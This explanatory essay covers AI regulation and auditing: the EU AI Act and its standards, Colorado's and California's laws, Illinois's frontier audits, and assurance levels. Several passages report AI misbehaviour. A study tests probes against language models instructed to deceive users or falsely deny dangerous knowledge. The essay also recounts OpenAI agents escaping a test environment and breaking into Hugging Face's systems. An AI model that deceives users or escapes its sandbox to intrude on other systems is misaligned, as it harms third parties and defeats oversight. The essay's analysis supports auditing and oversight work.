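The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists credit scoring as high-risk because a bad score can keep someone from getting a loan. If a software company sells a program that predicts whether loan applicants will repay, and a bank uses it to decide whom to lend to, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

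Article 9 requires the company to manage risks for as long as the program is on the market. It must identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, such as a landlord using the score to choose tenants. It must then reduce the risks to an acceptable level and test the program against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act therefore requires thresholds but lets the company choose them. One company might let its program reject up to 10 percent of the applicants who would have repaid, and another might allow 25 percent.

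Article 10 requires the company's training and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate steps against them. Article 10 does not set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently". If 200 of the 20,000 past loans in the data went to recent immigrants, and ten of those borrowers defaulted, the measured default rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could be between about 2 and 9 percent. Ten defaults are also too few to train the program to predict which immigrants are likely to repay. Article 10 does not specify a measure of bias either, although reasonable measures can conflict, as they did in Amsterdam.

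Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company must state the program's accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use. The choice of measure can make a bad program look good. Suppose 500 of 10,000 borrowers default:

| | Approves everyone | Screens applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters rejected | 0 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Good borrowers rejected | 0 of 9,500 | 950 of 9,500 |
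| Correct decisions | 95% | 88.5% |

The first program is useless to the bank, yet it has the higher accuracy. The Act is just as vague about robustness. The program should still work when its inputs contain errors, such as a monthly salary entered as a yearly one, but the Act doesn't specify how many errors it must handle.

Article 27 exempts most private deployers, but it applies to the bank because the bank scores people's credit. Before first using the program, the bank must assess the program's effects on fundamental rights. It must describe how it will use the score, who could be harmed and how, which staff will oversee the program, and how people can complain. It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority. The Act sets no level of harm at which the bank must give up the program.

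Finally, the company checks its own compliance. It compares its quality management and technical documents with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems such as facial recognition can currently require an outside assessor, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. AI built into products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require an outside assessor. The company that sells the credit score therefore chooses the threshold, runs the test and declares that it has passed. An authority can inspect the program later and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

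### How standards were meant to supply the measures

In European product law, legislators often write the essential requirements, and technical committees write harmonised standards that explain how to meet them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law. Authorities then presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to demonstrate compliance in another way.

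For the credit-scoring company, a good set of standards would specify how to test for bias, how to report accuracy and perhaps what results are good enough. Experts can also update a standard more easily than legislators can amend a law. But the people who would choose the thresholds are not elected. In November 2026, the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The complainant in an Ombudsman inquiry had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for the standards bodies and the range of experts on the committee.

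In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver the standards by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

Drafting is slow by design, because the committee has to agree on a draft, submit it to a public enquiry and resolve the comments. It was also writing rules on bias and fundamental rights, where it had less settled practice to copy than in electrical safety.

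In autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work on the standards. They postponed new projects that the Commission had not requested, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). They also asked for a small group of experts already active on the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Leaving this work to a small group also gives fewer people a say in the text.

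By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was in place, and the rest were still in development. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, on 12 July, and a Commission decision gave it legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

EN 18286, a quality management standard, follows Article 17 of the Act, which requires written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reports. The credit-scoring company can use the standard to show that it has a procedure for testing the program, but the standard does not set a limit on how many good borrowers the program may reject.

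The bias standard, prEN 18283, could come closer to setting agreed measures. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a Luxembourg government list, includes it among the drafts, and the standard's title contains the phrase "concepts, measures and requirements". Public descriptions don't make clear whether it will set any thresholds. It seems unlikely to set one maximum gap between groups for every service, because it has to work for exam scoring, hiring and credit. It could more easily require each provider to choose a measure, justify it and report the result. That would make providers' results easier to check, but providers would still set their own thresholds.

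Standards for general-purpose models, such as those used in most chatbots, are further behind. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026. It points the models' providers to a code of practice, but following the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies that don't want to wait for the European standards can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, published in 2023. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certifier then checks that these processes exist and that staff follow them.

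The certificate covers the organisation's management, not its services. Suppose the credit-scoring company measures a large gap between ethnic groups, records it, decides that the risk is acceptable under its own criteria and reviews the decision every year. The certifier could still approve the management system. A bank that sees the certificate learns that the company has a method for dealing with bias, but not how biased the program is.

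ISO/IEC 42001 also does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), a comparison for companies by the UK's standards body, BSI, finds nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that matches Article 17's requirement for a strategy for complying with the Act. But companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 don't have to start again. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* points them to a mapping between their existing system and the Act's duties.

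### The 2026 delay

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, dated 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its main reasons were delays in preparing the standards and in setting up the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules. Both delays had made compliance more expensive than expected.

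The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. The regulation also clarifies an exemption for older systems. If the company sells its first copy of the program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Companies therefore don't have to rebuild existing products, but they have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major improvements afterwards.

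Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and the EU has only given itself more time (Raposo 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). She is right that the delay leaves the wording of Articles 9 and 15 as open as before. The usefulness of the extra time depends on what the remaining standards contain.

The same regulation added a ban that shows how hard it is to avoid vague terms. Since 2 December 2026, providers have not been allowed to offer AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the provider has adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce"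 the likelihood of such images. An auditor could try 1,000 prompts on an image generator and count the failures, but the regulation does not specify how many would be too many.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

The credit-scoring company needs to know applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether its program treats ethnic groups differently. EU data protection law restricts the use of this sensitive data. (Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so the company can test for sex and age bias more easily.) Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems.

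The 2026 regulation deleted that paragraph and put a broader exception in a new Article 4a. It now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, such as the bank, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The exception applies before the high-risk rules do, so that providers can look for bias while they prepare. Anyone who relies on it must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough to find and correct the bias.
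- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the organisation protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

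In a January 2026 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to allow this only where strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The final text uses the words "strictly necessary" for both providers and deployers.

The exception removes a legal obstacle, but the bank would still have to get the data, either by asking applicants about their ethnic origin, which many might refuse to give, or by estimating it, as Meta did. The conditions that protect applicants also make an audit harder. If the bank may not share the data and must delete it after correcting the bias, an outside auditor who arrives a year later may have to rely on the bank's totals.

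For services that are not high-risk, testing for bias remains optional. Under the regulation, the broader exception "does not create any obligation" to do so. A shop could use the exception to check whether its chatbot serves ethnic groups equally well.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, addressed discrimination more directly. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful disparate treatment and unlawful disparate impact. The law covered systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care.

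US courts often judge "reasonable care" by asking whether someone took the precautions that a sensible person would have taken. Few earlier cases, however, showed what those precautions were for AI bias. Colorado's law therefore presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it completed a set of steps, such as an annual impact assessment and a risk management programme. It named ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the models for such a programme. A bank could therefore defend itself by pointing to its management system, without showing that its impact ratio or error rates met any particular level.

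Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. Legislators had postponed it to June 30, 2026, before a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce it that summer, and that a Trump administration order against state AI laws added to the uncertainty. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed the law's replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which had broad support from both parties (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

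### What replaced it

The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The table compares deployers' main duties under the two laws. Its right-hand column follows the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| | 2024 law | SB 26-189 |
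|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | No new duty, but existing discrimination laws apply |
| Looking for bias | Yearly impact assessment and review | Nothing required |
| Before the decision | Notice that the company uses AI | Notice that the company uses automated technology |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of wrong data, appeal | Plain description within 30 days, correction of wrong data, human review |
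| Records | Report discrimination to the attorney general | Keep records for three years |

Developers must tell deployers the system's purpose, the kinds of data they trained it on, and its known limits and risks. They must also announce significant updates. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before enforcing them.

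Colorado's law covers technology that has more than a trivial influence on a decision. An employer that gives a program's score and an interview equal weight would have to comply, although New York City's audit law would not cover that employer. But Colorado exempts advertising, many activities related to fraud prevention, and chatbots whose makers neither intend nor allow them to be used for important decisions. The law would therefore not cover Meta's delivery of housing ads, and it might not cover a tool like Amsterdam's Smart Check.

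Insurers, lenders and health-care organisations also get special treatment (Holland & Knight, 2026). When a lender refuses someone credit, for example, it can use the notice that federal law already requires, provided the notice also contains what Colorado requires.

Businesses had criticised the 2024 law's broad risk management duties and impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. When Polis signed that law, he complained that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. The federal government and its critics disagree over the same issue, known as disparate impact.

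The replacement law is clearer for companies, because a lender can check whether it sent a notice within 30 days far more easily than whether it took reasonable care. The law also keeps some financial pressure on developers and deployers to test for bias and avoid discrimination. If an automated decision violates existing discrimination law, a court must divide the fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

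But an applicant cannot see a pattern from a single notice. Suppose a lender rejects 30 percent of qualified applicants from one group and 20 percent from another. Even if every rejected applicant received a prompt, accurate notice, none of them would know about the gap. The 2024 law would have required the lender to assess the risk of such a gap. Under the new law, the lender may prefer not to measure it, because the result could help someone sue. New York's employers have a similar reason to keep their audits private.

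The right to human review applies only as far as review is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, and must consider the relevant evidence rather than simply default to the program's output. Applicants can demand the correction of wrong facts, but not of a score or prediction.

### Auditing duties that have no thresholds

An auditor can check many of these duties. For Colorado's notice requirement, the auditor can sample 200 rejected applicants and count how many received a notice on time. Human review is harder to check. If reviewers overturn 1 percent of decisions, they may be deferring to the program, or the program may be right 99 percent of the time. To find out which, the auditor could add 50 test cases in which the program's answer is plainly wrong and count how many the reviewers correct. The law does not set a minimum, so the auditor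 would still have to decide whether 40 out of 50 was good enough.

The EU's duties allow a deeper check because Article 9 requires providers to define their thresholds in advance. An auditor can verify that the credit-scoring company wrote down its threshold before the test and ran the test properly, and that the program passed. This prevents the company from choosing a fairness measure after seeing the results.

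A company can still choose a loose limit for its own bias test. Suppose two companies each find that their program wrongly rejects women 6 percentage points more often than men. If the first set a limit of 5 points and the second a limit of 10, the first fails its own test and the second passes, although their programs are equally biased. A company that expects an audit therefore has a reason to set a loose limit.

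An authority could reduce this problem by comparing providers. If most credit-scoring companies accept a gap of no more than 5 points, one that accepts 15 would have to explain why. Over time, the authority could use such comparisons to set a common threshold, although that threshold, like AILuminate's grades, would reflect what the industry can currently achieve. Colorado's attorney general will have less to compare, because the new law does not require anyone to test for bias. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the law's first fiscal year, assuming the attorney general's department would need 0.4 of a full-time position.

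## Who may audit an AI service, and what access auditors need

California does not yet restrict who may sell audits of AI services, but two laws that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, will begin to do so. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Both laws regulate auditors rather than AI services, so they do not specify what an audit should measure or how much of the system an auditor may see.

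### Registered auditors and designated ones

From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a companion-chatbot operator follows the policies Adam's Law requires would probably qualify. The dialect test of Amazon's shopping assistant probably would not, because the researchers examined the chatbot's answers rather than Amazon's controls.

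To register, an auditor pays a yearly fee and supplies its contact details, certifications, working methods and the laws under which it audits. It does not have to pass an exam or show any minimum experience, although the people it assigns must between them have the skills the audit needs. AB 1405 also sets rules on independence:

- The auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as one.
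- It may not audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.

An earlier draft would have made auditors wait 12 months after the audit before taking a job with the company, but the final text allows them to start the day after they finish.

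The auditor gives the company a report on the scope, results, deficiencies and limits of the audit, including any gaps in the auditor's access. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish this report or send it to the state. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of the law's rules on independence and report contents.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for IVOs, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Companies, universities and non-profits can apply. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical expertise and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result.

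Neither law requires any company to undergo an audit, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But Adam's Law, signed a day later, requires audits of companion chatbots. The first audits are due by January 1, 2029, the day registration becomes compulsory for auditors, so unregistered auditors could do much of the first round.

### The dispute over SB 813

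SB 813 has changed greatly since its first version, which would have let the Attorney General authorise private bodies to certify AI models (drafts in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, called this an "immunity shield" and noted that the organisation sponsoring the bill, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

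By June 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption and instead created a state commission to write separate standards for minimum compliance and advanced safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. In August legislators removed the commission and its standards, so the bill had a procedure for choosing auditors but no standards for them to apply.

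Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group that supported the bill, argued that the state should set outcomes such as safety and privacy and let independent experts verify them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). That argument fits the June version better than the final law, which sets no outcomes.

The committee's analysis contains a better argument for the final version of AB 1405. Earlier drafts of several California bills, including SB 53 on advanced models and SB 243 on companion chatbots, required independent audits, but neither of those two laws kept the requirement. Business groups said they opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 because AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no agreed procedures or rules of conduct. A register and a set of criteria begin to address both problems.

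The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, opposed both laws. In Business Software Alliance's *BSA Calls for Workable, Risk-Based AI Rules in California* (2026), it said they "put the cart before the horse". Its letter to the author of SB 813 (Business Software Alliance (2026)) makes these objections:

- California should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification.
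- The bill sets no minimum experience for IVOs and does not require anyone to validate their methods, yet a state designation will make them look credible.
- California's criteria could drift away from international standards.
- Companies may feel forced to buy "voluntary" audits, because courts can take an audit into account.
- Risk management programmes and impact assessments already exist and would work better.

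The objection about qualifications is the most convincing, because the final law specifies what the agency is to consider but not what it is to require. The objection about timing is weaker. The Alliance opposed rules for auditors because audits were not compulsory, while other business groups had opposed compulsory audits because there was no auditing profession. A legislature that accepted both arguments would adopt neither measure. An impact assessment that a company writes itself is also no substitute for an audit.

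### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI developers, a step California avoided, when SB 315 was signed on July 6, 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). The requirement applies to developers that build the most advanced ("frontier") models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. It takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

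| | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo an audit | Nobody | Nobody | Large frontier developers, every year |
| Who may audit | Registered auditors | Any auditor can apply to become an IVO | An independent third party |
| What the auditor checks | Controls needed to comply with state law | The risks of an AI system | Whether the developer complies with its safety framework |
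| Who sees the results | The audited company | No rule | State officials see the report, the public at least a summary |
| Date | Registration compulsory from January 2029 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Audits from January 2028 |

Under the Illinois law, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

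The audit measures a developer against its own promises, as *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out. A developer that promises less can therefore pass more easily, like a provider that sets itself a loose threshold under the EU's AI Act. The frameworks also concern catastrophic risks, such as weapons and models that escape their developer's control, so an auditor could approve a company whose chatbot leaks private conversations or serves some groups badly.

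Congress is considering similar duties. Under a June 2026 draft bill, the Great American AI Act, federally licensed IVOs would audit large frontier developers twice a year.

### Three simulated audits

How much an auditor needs to see depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by simulating three kinds of audit. In each one, a small neural network called a probe plays the auditor. The researchers trained it on cases with known answers, tested it on new ones, and varied three resources:

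- **Access.** At the lowest level, the probe sees only the model's answer. The next level adds a numerical score or word probabilities. Further levels add the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, one layer at a time from the output back towards the input.
- **Data.** This is the number of queries and responses the probe can use.
- **Computing power.** The researchers represented this by the size of the probe.

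**Estimating a fairness gap.** Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding some of them for treating two groups differently. The probe had to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between the groups. With the larger probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, while deeper access to the model cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

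The gap between two groups is the difference between the model's average outputs for each, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs and mainly needs enough of them. If a model approves about half of each group and an auditor sends *n* queries, half for each group, the standard error of the measured gap is 1/√*n*, which is 10 percentage points for 100 queries and 1 point for 10,000.

**Detecting falsified responses.** To pass an audit, a developer could secretly return the model's response to a different input. For example, an auditor might submit a woman's loan application and receive the model's answer for a man's. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and chose substitute responses that reversed the original prediction with equal confidence. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a falsified response as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent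 to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A probe given only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, access to the numerical score added 0.08, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the total to about 0.69. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains more information about what the model received. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

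To study lie detection, the researchers used transcripts from four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In some transcripts, the model had instructions to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not those instructions.

With the reply text alone, the best scores ranged from 0.78 for one model to 0.91 for another. Adding the first internal layer raised scores by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised them by 0.01 or less. A probe with 100 transcripts and one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access (0.90). A probe with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

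But the probes had mostly learned to recognise one kind of lie. On other kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knew something dangerous, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and all the data. On one of these other kinds, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra training data often made these results slightly worse.

| Audit task | More queries | Deeper access | Larger probe |
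|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (error) | Down 0.04–0.10 | Down 0.01–0.03 | Down 0.02–0.10 |
| Falsified responses (score) | Helps up to about 100 queries | Up from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Little effect |
| Lies of a familiar kind (score) | Up 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Up 0.13 from the first internal layer | Up 0.035 at most |

The fairness and falsification results come from tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a commercial hiring tool or chatbot. Other auditing methods might also do better than these probes with the same resources. The general pattern is more believable because each case has a plain reason for it.

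A law should match an auditor's access to the purpose of the audit. An auditor measuring a hiring tool's impact ratios needs plenty of real applicants' records more than access to the model's internals. New York's auditors often lacked enough of these records. An auditor who suspects the provider of cheating needs access to the internals or a way to test the public service unannounced, as researchers did with Meta's housing-ad system.

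AB 1405 gives auditors no right to any particular access. When companies set the terms of access, those terms can be narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

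### Levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how far the auditor had to trust the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this:

| Level | What it means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
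| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels rate the audit rather than the service. An AAL-1 auditor might see too little of a chatbot to find dangers that an auditor could find in a thorough AAL-2 audit. A standard would therefore need to set both a minimum audit level and a result the service must achieve.

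The highest level is so hard to reach because the company supplies most of the evidence, as the falsified-response experiment shows. Financial auditors have the same problem. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before the company admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Auditing an AI company is harder because nobody outside it can confirm which model produced an answer, whereas a financial auditor can ask a bank whether money is there.

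Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, for example after a new release. This would suit services that change every few weeks better than a yearly certificate would. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that half of their scale is beyond current methods.

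### Auditors paid by the companies they check

California allows the audited company to pay the auditor. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor that writes a critical report can still lose next year's contract.

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, the year before it collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, and required those companies to wait a year before hiring a member of the audit team for certain senior posts. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms.

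These reforms did not make audits reliable. In 2023 inspections, PCAOB staff found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 46 percent of the audits reviewed. The staff select many of the audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But AI auditors have no equivalent of the detailed accounting rules and licensing system that financial auditors have had for decades.

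Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. California's agency will have less power over registered auditors, because AB 1405 lets it investigate reports of misconduct but does not provide for routine inspections. New York City's hiring law also relied on complaints, and the city found few violations. However, AB 1405 protects auditors' employees who report wrongdoing, and employees are more likely than the public to know about it.

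Changing who pays the auditor may help more. In a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) compared the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, with one that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. It also depended on having a pollution limit and an instrument that anyone could use to recheck a reading.

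Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators of advanced models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Neither California law provides such funding.

### Trade secrets and the SOC 2 model

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used only ordinary queries to copy a model's abilities, extract its training data or work out details of its design. An auditor who can send unlimited queries could do the same, and one with access to the model's internals could leak far more.

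Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Anthropic's proposal would let evaluators see its unredacted risk reports and publish their own view of whether the redactions were appropriate. Outsiders otherwise cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. Under SB 813, an IVO may redact its yearly report to the state, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

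Software companies already use a confidential audit report called SOC 2. A firm that stores customers' data describes its system and controls, and an accountant tests them against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Customers usually receive the full report, including any tests that failed, under a confidentiality agreement.

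AI audits could copy two features of SOC 2 audits, which test a company's controls over time and give customers detailed results. But the company being audited chooses which system the report covers and writes its own controls. Security is the only required subject, so the company can leave out privacy. An AI company could therefore show customers a clean SOC 2 report that doesn't cover what its chatbot does with their conversations.

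A company with a clean audit report can still be breached. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, had SOC 2 reports when an intruder used a stolen password to enter its customer-support system in 2023.

SOC 2 may directly shape California's AI audits, because accountants who use the exemption in AB 1405 must follow the AICPA's attestation standards, which also govern SOC 2 reports. Those standards cover how accountants gather evidence and word an opinion, but they don't set a limit on how many harmful answers a chatbot may give.

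### Liability for a wrong certificate

A person hurt by a dangerous service that an auditor approved can try to sue the company, the auditor or both. The first version of SB 813 would have made it harder to sue a developer that held a certificate, so users would have borne much of the harm from a careless audit. Under the final law, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Business Software Alliance complains that the law does not explain who identifies these standards or how. It also asked legislators to state that the lack of an audit cannot by itself prove negligence, but the final text does not say this.

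Neither law specifies when an injured user can sue the auditor. AB 1405 provides for removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General. Older California cases support different answers. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors had lost money in a computer company whose accounts the auditor had approved. The state's Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client, but that people the auditor intended to rely on the report can sue over careless false statements in it. The court was concerned that broader liability would be out of proportion to the auditor's fault.

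In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping, because the shoes carried the magazine's seal of approval and the seal invited shoppers to trust them. A parent who chooses a chatbot because it displays an auditor's seal is more like this shopper than like the investors. AB 1405 requires only a confidential report to the company, which would give the parent a much weaker claim.

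Heavy liability could leave few firms willing to audit AI services, or make insurance too expensive for small ones. Too little liability lets careless auditors undercut careful ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith if they follow established best practices. For most AI services those practices do not exist yet, so a court would have little basis for deciding whether an auditor who missed a fault had been careless.
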